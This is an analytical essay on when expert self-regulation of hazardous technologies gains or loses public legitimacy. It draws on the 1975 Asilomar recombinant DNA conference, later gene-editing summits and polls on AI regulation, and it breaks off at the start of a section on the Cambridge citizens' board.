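# When Expert Self-Regulation of a Risky Technology Gains or Loses Public Legitimacy

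## What expert self-regulation is, and what public legitimacy means

In expert self-regulation, the people or firms that carry out a risky activity write its safety rules and mostly enforce them themselves. Doctors have run their own disciplinary systems, and molecular biologists have drafted containment rules for their own experiments. Nuclear operators, chemical makers and, most recently, artificial intelligence companies have written safety programmes for their own plants and products. Some of these arrangements lasted for decades with little public objection, but in other cases legislatures took the authority away. Explaining the difference requires clear terms, because "the public trusted the scientists" can mean several things, and some can be true when others are not.

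### From private code to statute

Self-regulation usually means a group regulating itself. In *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, Ogus (1997) describes it as a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that produces results individual market behaviour would not. The term is also commonly used, more loosely, for a single company's internal standards.

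The British communications regulator, Ofcom, places such arrangements on a four-step scale in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008): no regulation, self-regulation, co-regulation and statute. Co-regulation differs from self-regulation in having a legal backstop, a power that a public authority can use if the industry fails to keep its own rules. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) also describes meta-regulation, in which government deliberately induces firms to create their own internal rules. The table adds meta-regulation to the scale, along with voluntary restraint, the loosest form of all. The mobile phone and Dutch examples come from Ofcom, and the two nuclear examples come from a historical essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

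| Step | Who writes and enforces the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint | Individuals agree to hold back, and nobody can compel them | In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold findings on nuclear fission; some journals cooperated |
| Private code | An industry or profession writes and applies the rules, with no public backstop | British mobile operators' 2004 code on young people's access to commercial content |
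| Meta-regulation | Government induces firms to write rules, and the firms choose the content | A law that makes every factory draw up its own safety plan |
| Co-regulation | Practitioners write or apply the rules, and a public authority can approve, check or enforce them | NICAM, the Dutch system for classifying audiovisual media |
| Statute | A legislature or agency writes the rules, and officials enforce them | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material |

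A single scale is a simplification. Ogus uses two, one for autonomy from government and one for legal force, and an arrangement can rank high on both. For example, a professional body that controls licences writes its own rules, and breaking them can end a career. A code may also be voluntary even though a minister has approved it. Real schemes do not always fit one step on the scale. Ofcom counted the mobile code as a success for self-regulation, although a subsidiary of the premium-rate phone services regulator ran the classification and Ofcom itself reviewed the results.

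### Why societies delegate, and why they worry about it

Suppose six companies fly heavy cargo drones over a city. Their engineers have agreed on a code that covers maximum weights, battery checks, routes and the conditions for grounding a fleet. The city council could write its own rules, but it would need people who understand rotor failure, and most of them work for the six companies.

In the economists' version of the case for delegation, which Ogus sets out, the legislature is a principal looking for the cheapest competent agent. Practitioners already have the technical knowledge. They can monitor each other at lower cost, partly because the people they inspect trust them, and they can amend an informal rule without waiting for a formal procedure. The industry also pays for the administration, whereas taxpayers would normally fund a public agency. The group also has a reason to be strict,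 because its members share a reputation. If one company's drone falls on a street, customers may desert all six companies, so the other five have reason to police the worst operator.

The reputation argument is weaker for dangerous technologies because it relies on customers taking their business elsewhere, and someone who lives under a flight path may not be a customer of any of the companies. Ogus argues that society can safely let firms set standards without legal force if firms compete, consumers are well informed and there are no externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the transaction. A hazardous technology fails the last condition almost by definition. The legal critics he surveys find private rule-making hardest to tolerate when it affects third parties. They also object to one body writing the rules, interpreting them, judging the accused and setting the penalty.

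A profession can also regulate in its own interest, by writing "quality" standards that mainly keep competitors out. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". Studies in Ogus's survey found that licensing raised earnings beyond what training and responsibility would explain among lawyers, dentists and even dry cleaners, but the results for architects and several medical professions were less conclusive. Most of this research concerns prices and entry to the trade, so it bears only indirectly on safety. The evidence on enforcement is more relevant. Researchers who studied advertising and commodity exchanges found that self-regulating bodies acted aggressively against their own members only when they saw a threat of state intervention. If that holds generally, some private codes succeed because of the threat of legislation.

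Ofcom concluded that self-regulation tends to work where the industry as a whole wants the problem solved and no single firm gains by staying out or breaking the code. Respondents to its 2008 consultation cited the Press Complaints Commission, the British newspapers' own complaints body, as an example of self-regulation. By April 2012 Ofcom was submitting evidence to the Leveson inquiry on the future of press regulation. In the note it supplied, which appears in the UK Parliament Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom was blunter than in its earlier guidance. It wrote that self-regulation is unlikely to be effective where corporate and public interests diverge, and that co-regulation can struggle too, though usually less.

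### Four outcomes that people run together

One resident of the drone city accepts the technology and orders groceries by drone every week. She also trusts the engineers to be honest and good at their jobs. She can consistently hold these views while denying that the engineers have the right to decide whose roofs the routes cross, and she has signed a petition for a city law. A historian who recorded only her drone use and her trust in the engineers would call the code a success, while one who recorded only the petition would probably call it a backlash, meaning organised opposition that shows in law, lawsuits, boycotts or protest.

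Polls on AI show that such combinations are common. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of those who said they love the technology. Evidently, many people who use or even love AI are not content to leave the rules to its makers. But wanting more regulation does not necessarily mean trusting government to provide it. When respondents picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, independent experts outside both government and the industry came first with 48%, while a new federal agency got 33% and AI companies got 21%.

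Navigator also publishes guidance on political messaging, so a second pollster's results are useful. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Low trust and demand for law coincide in those figures, so they cannot show what happens when trust is high. Opinion about scientists is more useful. Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans in 2024, and 77% in 2025, had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Yet only 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in public policy debates on scientific issues, while 48% wanted them to stick to establishing facts, and 43% thought scientists make better policy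 decisions on such issues than other people do (Pew Research Center, 2024). Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) highlighted the gap between the 67% of Democrats and the 35% of Republicans who favoured an active role.

These questions are an imperfect proxy, since someone could want biologists to stay out of politics and still be happy for them to run their own laboratories. But the numbers do show that people can trust a group's motives without wanting to give it the authority to decide.

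### Legitimacy

Public legitimacy is the third of the four outcomes, acceptance of the experts' right to make the rules. The standard definition in organisational research, from Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), is "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a "socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". Since legitimacy is the audience's perception, a technically excellent code can lack it. It is also generalised, which means it attaches to the self-regulating body as a whole and can survive a particular bad decision.

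Suchman also sorted legitimacy by its source. It is pragmatic when the audience thinks the arrangement serves its interests, moral when the audience approves on principle, and cognitive when the arrangement seems so natural that nobody thinks of an alternative. Suchman later revised the definition. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter he co-wrote, recounts the advice to drop "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation. The drone companies, for example, might be widely admired even if residents think the companies have no right to draw the map.

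Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) centres on that gap. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully, and he argues that good performance does not create this belief. His main evidence is social media, where platforms greatly widened access to speech but still faced a crisis over who had authorised a handful of companies to govern it. That history fits his thesis, but many people also thought the platforms were performing badly, so it is a less clean test than he suggests.

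Public silence about an organisation is hard to interpret. Deephouse and colleagues say an organisation can be accepted, proper, debated or illegitimate. "Accepted" means that nobody has actively judged it recently, and "proper" means that somebody has and it passed. They consider passive acceptance the more secure of the two. That seems right for an ordinary food company, but passive acceptance is less secure for a hazardous activity, because one accident can prompt people to judge something they had never thought about.

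The political scientist Fritz Scharpf offers a reason why such silence can end abruptly. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), he argues that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. For decades few people questioned the European institutions, and he thinks this may well have been because their policies did not seem to violate anything voters cared about strongly. The institutions' right to decide became an issue when they moved into matters such as security and employment. Similarly, the drone code might go unchallenged for years while the routes cross warehouses, then meet fierce opposition when they cross a school, even though the code has not changed. The apparent consent of the early years would have been acquiescence, an absence of opposition that may reflect only inattention or lack of power.

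### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf also distinguishes two reasons people accept the decisions of those who govern them. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", rests on the belief that decisions respond to what the governed want. In the drone city, this would mean that residents help choose the routes or elect a council that can reject them. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", rests on the belief that decisions solve common problems, which here would mean that the drones deliver parcels without anything falling on people.

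Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added a third term, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between input and output. It depends on whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. For the drone code, that means asking whether the committee publishes its minutes and answers complaints, and whether its inspectors own shares in the companies they inspect.

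Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. Residents who had no say may accept a code that has a spotless safety record, and residents who chose the routes may forgive a mishap. Good process can't make up for failures in the other two, but bad process damages both. Careful minutes won't reassure residents if drones keep crashing on their street. But if residents voted for the routes, five years passed without an accident, and a newspaper then found that an inspector had been passing faulty batteries as a favour, the clean record would look like luck and the vote would look as if it had been based on false information.

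Schmidt makes a theoretical argument based on scholarship about the European Union, and did not set out to measure what any public believes. Scharpf is stricter about the trade-off, and holds that strength on one dimension never fully makes up for what is missing on another. He notes that even independent central banks and regulators keep a link to voters, because a legislature gave them their purpose and can revoke their independence. A purely private code has no such link, so it depends unusually heavily on results.

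### What to compare, and how far comparison can go

This suggests seven features that may explain why some arrangements last. Participation, on the input side, means that people outside the expert group help set the agenda or make the decision. Consulting them afterwards is a weaker form. Breadth within a profession is easily mistaken for participation. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is famous as a model of responsibility, but its participants were almost all life scientists. Ofcom's list of good practice includes "significant industry participation", which a code could achieve if every company took part and no residents did.

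Three features belong to the process: transparency, the independence of the checkers, and the power to enforce. Transparency is outsiders' access to the rules, the reasons for them, and the record of compliance and failure. Schmidt notes that openness does not amount to accountability until a specific forum can scrutinise what it reveals, so the checkers' independence counts separately. It depends on who appoints them, who pays them and whether they can publish. The power to enforce is the plainest of the three, and means that someone can stop the activity, for example by grounding a fleet.

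The output side includes the record of accidents, scandals and near misses. This record is less objective than it seems, because an industry that hides its failures can have a cleaner record than one that reports them.

The remaining two features, breadth of framing and commercial stake, apply to the whole scheme. Breadth of framing is the range of harms the rules cover. The drone engineers might treat falling objects as the only risk and leave out noise, cameras and delivery drivers' jobs. Residents who care about cameras will then find even a perfectly enforced code irrelevant. Deephouse and colleagues recall an older distinction between performance challenges, which accuse an organisation of failing at its task, and value challenges, which dispute the task itself. Better battery checks answer only performance challenges. Commercial stake is what the rule-writers stand to gain from a lenient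 rule, and it affects how outsiders interpret every other feature.

Comparing famous cases on these features has serious limits. There are about as many features as well-documented cases, so several explanations will usually fit. The cases are famous because something dramatic happened in them, while thousands of private codes unknown outside their trades go unstudied. The cases also differ in more than who wrote the rules. British embryo research and European crop biotechnology, for example, differ in their moral stakes, in who benefits and in how much money is involved. Hindsight also biases the comparison, because anyone who knows that an arrangement collapsed will look for what it kept secret.

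The essay in Issues in Science and Technology compares nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph, and concludes that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough" to sustain public trust. Three cases are too few to support "never", and the essay itself concedes that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI. The British mobile code is a possible counterexample, although a low-stakes one.

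Comparing cases is a better way to rule out claims than to prove them. If trust lasted for decades somewhere without public participation, participation is not strictly necessary for trust, though it may help. The order of events can also rule out causes, since a feature that changed only after opinion had turned cannot have caused the turn. Experiments can vary one feature while holding the rest constant, but their respondents have nothing at stake in the answer.

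## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and its legacy

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different sources, often from species that do not exchange genes in nature. They use enzymes to cut DNA at particular sequences, and some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that will join to any other DNA with matching ends. They then insert the foreign piece into a carrier called a vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome). Inside a bacterium, the vector copies itself and the foreign gene, so a flask of bacteria can produce large amounts of one gene and sometimes of the protein it codes for, such as human insulin. Much of the early fear arose because the usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, and other strains of this species live in the human gut.

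In 1974 molecular biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, and in 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to write safety rules. Scientists have cited the episode ever since as a precedent for governing themselves, while historians still disagree about whether the public accepted it.

### The first worries, 1971 to 1973

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Fredrickson (1991) gives the fullest account of what followed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, though he is not a neutral witness, since he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and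 was responsible for its recombinant DNA rules. According to Fredrickson, Pollack objected to using a bacterium that grows in people's guts and reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. The virus had already reached the public in contaminated lots of polio vaccine. That autumn, after consulting other scientists, Berg postponed the experiment.

Some biologists were already discussing much broader questions than laboratory accidents. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a class Mertz had taken at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the biologist Ethan Signer covered therapeutic, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Signer later called for a social discussion of who should decide how gene manipulation is used. The scientists who went on to concentrate on accidents could therefore have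 taken up other questions.

An early private rule worked poorly. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis he had ways to force him to share them. Lewis persuaded the NIH to make recipients sign a memorandum acknowledging the hazards and agreeing to precautions. Fredrickson notes that several researchers who signed did not keep to it.

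In January 1973 about 100 biomedical scientists met at Asilomar to review the risks of tumour viruses. The organisers made no effort to invite the press. One participant suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for progress against cancer, and Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. That June, at an informal research meeting called a Gordon Conference, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that he and his colleagues had joined plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The scientists still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study and published the request in *Science*.

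### The 1974 moratorium

The Academy turned to Berg, who chose the members of the study group himself. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 covered new plasmids that might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to make toxins. Type 2 covered joining DNA from tumour or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. The letter also asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not defer, any plan to join animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. It called for an NIH advisory committee to write guidelines and for an international meeting of "involved scientists". The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential risk, with few experimental data.

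Nobody could enforce the moratorium, yet everyone observed it, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The field's small size probably helped. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did this work, which made it possible to keep things under control. Fredrickson notes that France's state research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its review of grants, so compliance there was not entirely voluntary.

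The committee's membership affected whose research it would restrict. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford plasmid researcher, learned that the planning meeting had included no plasmid experts and worried that its proposals would single out his field. He threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter, and Cohen did. If a specialist at Berg's own university was included only after making a threat, a laboratory technician or a nearby resident had little chance of influencing the draft.

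### The meeting of February 1975

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, and Berg made the final decisions on whom to invite. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American research, governmental and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's list has 16 reporters, four lawyers, and scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle, but nobody from an environmental group, a trade union or a city council.

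The reporters had to agree to file nothing until the conference ended. They could tape the sessions to prepare their stories but could not broadcast the recordings. Their coverage afterwards was mostly respectful. The organisers made their own tapes but published no proceedings, and they proposed that the Academy keep the tapes and prohibit copying. These arrangements gave the public a good deal of information about the meeting, but only after the decisions had been made.

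Most of the sessions were technical. David Baltimore, a virologist and co-organiser, opened by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the second day, the working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which members of the group had experience with organisms that cause them, and they conceded that they had too little. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist, promoted a different kind of safeguard called biological containment, which means disabling the bacteria and vectors so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory.

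On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. The signatories, who included Signer and the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, wrote that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had not shut out every critic, since Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not attend. But Beckwith was himself a biologist, so his presence would not have brought in the wider public.

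That evening the lawyers explained negligence and strict liability. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. His account fits the research, described earlier, in which self-regulating bodies acted firmly only when they saw a threat of state intervention.

The organising committee worked through the night on a draft statement. The next morning Berg had until noon to get agreement, and at first he resisted formal votes. Brenner forced a vote on the proposition that work should proceed with safeguards, and it passed overwhelmingly. Cohen protested at the end that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against the provisional statement, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson later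 said he had voted for it only because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

The final text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set four levels of containment, with stricter levels for higher estimated risk.

| Containment | Intended for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, drinking or smoking, prompt disinfection |
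| Low | New organisms that the evidence suggests will not be appreciably more infectious, harder to treat or different in their ecological behaviour | The above, plus no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | The above, plus gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, and weakened hosts and vectors |
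| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

DNA from mammals and birds generally required moderate containment, because it was more likely to carry viruses dangerous to people. Researchers could usually work with DNA from frogs or insects in a low-risk laboratory if they used the safest available vector. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres using DNA able to make potentially harmful products.

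### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Grace reports that the organisers explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The weapons question was timely. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a history of notable absentees, treats the weapons issue as one of the meeting's most significant and least studied aspects. It links the omission to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and campaigner against biological weapons.

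*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives a longer list of omissions. Its authors come mainly from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how societies make, govern and dispute science. The essay says that the participants left out the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. It also says that the agenda excluded ethics and that the participants never discussed the difference between laboratory and industrial scale.

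The conference documents support the point about release but not all of the other points. The programme had a session on "ethical and legal concerns", although the lawyers mostly talked about liability and regulation. The ten-litre limit restricted scale, and the statement warned that serious problems might arise from large-scale use "in industry, medicine and agriculture" and named ecological disruption as a hazard. The participants mentioned several of the wider dangers briefly, but wrote detailed rules only for accidental escape from a laboratory.

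The Asilomar agenda did not include commerce, although commercial interest in the technology had already begun. Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi reports that Berg already knew of the effort. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976 to exploit the technology. Stanford argued that a patent would protect safety by helping it control how the technology was used. Yi finds little evidence for that in the competition that followed, and notes that researchers in San Francisco breached the new rules while cloning the insulin gene. Most of the people at Asilomar had no stake in the patent, but an outsider who learned of it later could reasonably ask why a conference on how to resume the work had not discussed who would profit.

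### From the conference to federal rules

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. After a public review of a draft, the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines kept four levels of physical containment, added a separate scale for weakened bacteria and vectors, and required local biosafety committees. Compliance was a condition of NIH funding but voluntary for companies and other privately funded laboratories.

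By then the arrangement had become co-regulation for anyone with a federal grant. Scientists still wrote most of the rules, but a government agency issued them and could withdraw a laboratory's funding. Later admirers of scientific self-government often leave out the agency's role, but the rules it backed lasted for decades, while the private moratorium lasted seven months.

The politics turned hostile anyway. Senator Edward Kennedy, who led the Senate's health subcommittee, objected in 1975 that the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The meeting was not literally private, since more than a dozen reporters attended. His complaint makes better sense as one about authority, because no elected official had asked the scientists to hold the vote. Opponents sought court injunctions, legislators drafted bills, and towns held hearings, most famously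 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Fredrickson, who had no reason to exaggerate the trouble, describes half a decade of recriminations.

Kennedy's bill would have set up a national commission for biology comparable to those regulating atomic energy. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), Kennedy put off action in September 1977. The legislation later died in a House committee, partly because its chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee handling the legislation disliked each other. Further attempts in 1978 also failed. Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills, and Jasanoff and her co-authors credit them with consistently heading off legislation. The bills' failure is not good evidence that the public was content with the existing rules, because lobbying and a feud between two congressmen can stop a bill regardless of public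 opinion.

In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH first substantively relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. Around the same time the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the advisory committee and opened more of its seats to people from fields such as law, ethics and public health. After further revisions, Baltimore and a colleague on the committee proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary. The NIH kept them compulsory for its grantees, but by 1982 most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

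Jasanoff and her co-authors call the outside members "token" and doubt that they affected policy. Their effect is hard to judge because they arrived just as the rules loosened and reassuring evidence accumulated, and no engineered organism had caused an epidemic. Any of these could have calmed the dispute. The 1975 meeting did not settle public trust, since the worst of the conflict came after it.

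### Success, needless alarm or exclusion

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that, at the conference's fiftieth anniversary, the historian Luis Campos described three competing stories about it. In the first, Asilomar is a model of ethical self-governance. In the second, the scientists needlessly disrupted their own work. In the third, they formed an exclusive elite.

Berg became the best-known advocate of the first story. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that the meeting had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, called it a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. There is a lot to support them. Competitive researchers stopped promising experiments before anyone had been hurt, and then accepted burdensome restrictions. Grace also notes that the improvements in laboratory safety were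 useful whether or not the feared organisms were possible.

The clean safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge must ignore both the record and the later medical benefits, because nobody at the meeting could have known about either. He is right if the question is whether the scientists decided well. But the record has to count in explaining why the public later accepted the arrangement, and the rules' output legitimacy may have depended heavily on the hazard having been small all along.

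Watson came to hold the second view. He had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him calling the pause "a silly emotional response". The restrictions did disrupt research. Xconomy describes how the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis left his own laboratory to work under tighter security at Cold Spring Harbor. Berg was also close to this view for a while. According to Distillations, he wrote to a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He left that period out when he later celebrated Asilomar.

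Much of the argument that the alarm was needless relies on later knowledge. Anderson's version is stronger because he and a British colleague presented evidence at the meeting itself that the laboratory strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. He later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad" with almost no experience of pathogens. His complaint is also about exclusion, though the people he thought were missing were specialists in infectious disease.

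The historian Sheldon Krimsky set out an early form of the third reading in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). As Fredrickson summarises it, Krimsky criticised the selection of participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the control of dissent. Krimsky suggested asking health organisations for nominations and inviting environmental and occupational health groups, but admitted that a more open process might have lost control of the issues. The historians Susan Wright and Charles Weiner developed the argument, Wright by comparing American and British policy and Weiner by interviewing the participants. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that the scientists narrowed the subject to the risks they understood best, which obliged everyone else to defer to them.

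*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the German and American debates, offers some support for this reading. It finds that the American media debate of about 1975 to 1977 moved away from the ethics of altering human beings and towards regulation, scientific autonomy and the public's part in decisions. How the scientists had made the rules therefore became controversial. But the debate also covered escaping microbes, the danger the scientists had chosen to discuss, so their framing of risk was more widely accepted than their claim to authority.

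A rival explanation for the uproar, close to Watson's, is that people are likely to become frightened when leading biologists announce that their own experiments may be too dangerous to continue, regardless of who attended the conference. Dissident scientists then spread the alarm in university towns. Blaming the uproar on exclusion requires evidence that a more open meeting would have produced less conflict, which a single case cannot provide.

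### Does self-governance breed distrust?

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, extends the exclusion argument to the long run. He argues that scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence and secure their autonomy in the short run, but that the practice has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

The case for this thesis would be stronger if surveys repeated over decades on who should make the rules for genetic research showed that support for leaving them to scientists fell after a calm period. The fall should be larger in fields that governed themselves than in comparable fields under statute. People should also object to the experts' control before an accident or scandal gives them another reason to.

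None of the American polls discussed here tracked opinion about the right to make the rules from before 1975 onwards. In *Science* in September 1973, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni discussed a poll on public attitudes to institutions and saw no ground for "hysterical alarm" about science. The General Social Survey found that roughly four in ten Americans had a great deal of confidence in the leaders of the scientific community through the 1970s and 1980s, with no collapse after Asilomar. In a 1986 national survey for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, most respondents wanted genetic engineering research to continue, and most also wanted it strictly regulated. Recent polls on AI show the same combination.

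The order of events also fits Hurlbut's thesis poorly. Organised opposition peaked within about two years of the meeting, then faded as the rules loosened. If the public acquiesced, it did so mainly after the backlash. His thesis is more plausible if it covers all the later disputes over biology, from genetically modified crops to embryonic stem cells. Jasanoff and her co-authors point out that institutions kept adding layers of oversight. Watson, as first director of the Human Genome Project, set aside money for research on its ethical and social implications because he feared that critics would otherwise call him "a closet eugenicist". His fear shows that a leading scientist expected distrust, but not how many people felt it or whether Asilomar had caused it.

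### Gene editing and the limits of the model

Scientists turned to the Asilomar precedent again in 2015 over CRISPR, a cheap and precise method for editing genes. In March a group including Baltimore and Berg proposed a worldwide moratorium on changes to the human genome that children could inherit. The US science academies then called an international summit, citing Asilomar as a guide, and held it in Washington that December with the British and Chinese academies as partners. The summit's organisers went further than the 1975 conference by stating that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed application. They did not say how to measure such a consensus, and they had no power to stop a scientist who went ahead.

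In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Baltimore, who was chairing the second summit in Hong Kong that week, called it a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. Several American researchers had known something of He's plans but had raised no public alarm. This weakens the argument that practitioners can monitor each other with little effort, since colleagues may know about a planned violation but have no duty to report it and nobody obvious to tell. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

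Comparing later scientists with those of 1974 is not entirely fair, because the earlier scientists needed the cooperation of only a small group that depended largely on public grants. A voluntary pause works best when the group that agrees to it includes nearly everyone able to do the experiment. Imperiale told Connecticut Public that the tools have since become cheaper and easier to use and that access is now widespread, so he finds it hard to imagine another meeting like Asilomar. He has also come to believe that researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward.

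### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers had tried to correct the narrowness of the 1975 conference. Participants came from 25 countries and included social scientists, artists, government and industry representatives and members of indigenous organisations (Making Science Public, *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*). Fifty places went to young "Next Generation Leaders", including Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds and wrote critically about the event (Kosmehl 2025). The programme this time included biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms.

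Wider attendance did not satisfy everyone. CBAN (2025), a Canadian network critical of biotechnology, joined groups from around the world in warning against letting scientists determine the future of biotechnology and regulate their own research. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, had argued in *Science* a month earlier that the celebrated 1975 model may have hindered scientists from considering global public concerns, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). Even *On Trust* (Kong, 2025), a document from the meeting itself, described the participants as having formed a "collective bubble". The organisers still chose whom to admit, and inviting a more diverse group gives no more say to those left out.

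The meeting produced 27 documents called "entreaties", which the participants defined as humble but urgent requests for engagement. Each was written by a subset of attendees and needed support from only 10% of them all to be published. In her August 2026 essay for Making Science Public, Brigitte Nerlich compares the entreaties with the 1975 statement using speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. She argues that the scientists in 1975 made a promise, which the NIH could turn into binding rules. The entreaties ask other people to act, so those who endorsed them took on no obligation. In her view, the later meeting was more honest about disagreement but spread responsibility so widely that nobody could be held accountable. The public was mostly an audience for both meetings.

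Nerlich's contrast is useful but probably gives too much weight to wording. A government can legislate on a proposal even if the people who made it have promised nothing. The scientists of 1975 also had an advantage unrelated to their phrasing, because a single agency funded much of the American research and its new committee was due to meet the next day. The 2025 participants were addressing companies, governments and laboratories in many countries, across five broad subjects, and no comparable funder could have made their 27 texts conditions of a grant.

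## The Cambridge citizens' board on recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1977

Scientists made the decisions at Asilomar, and the public heard about them afterwards. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, paused some of the research those decisions covered and asked a group of residents whether it was safe enough to continue. This was an early test of what public participation adds to rules experts have already written.

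### How a building project reached the council

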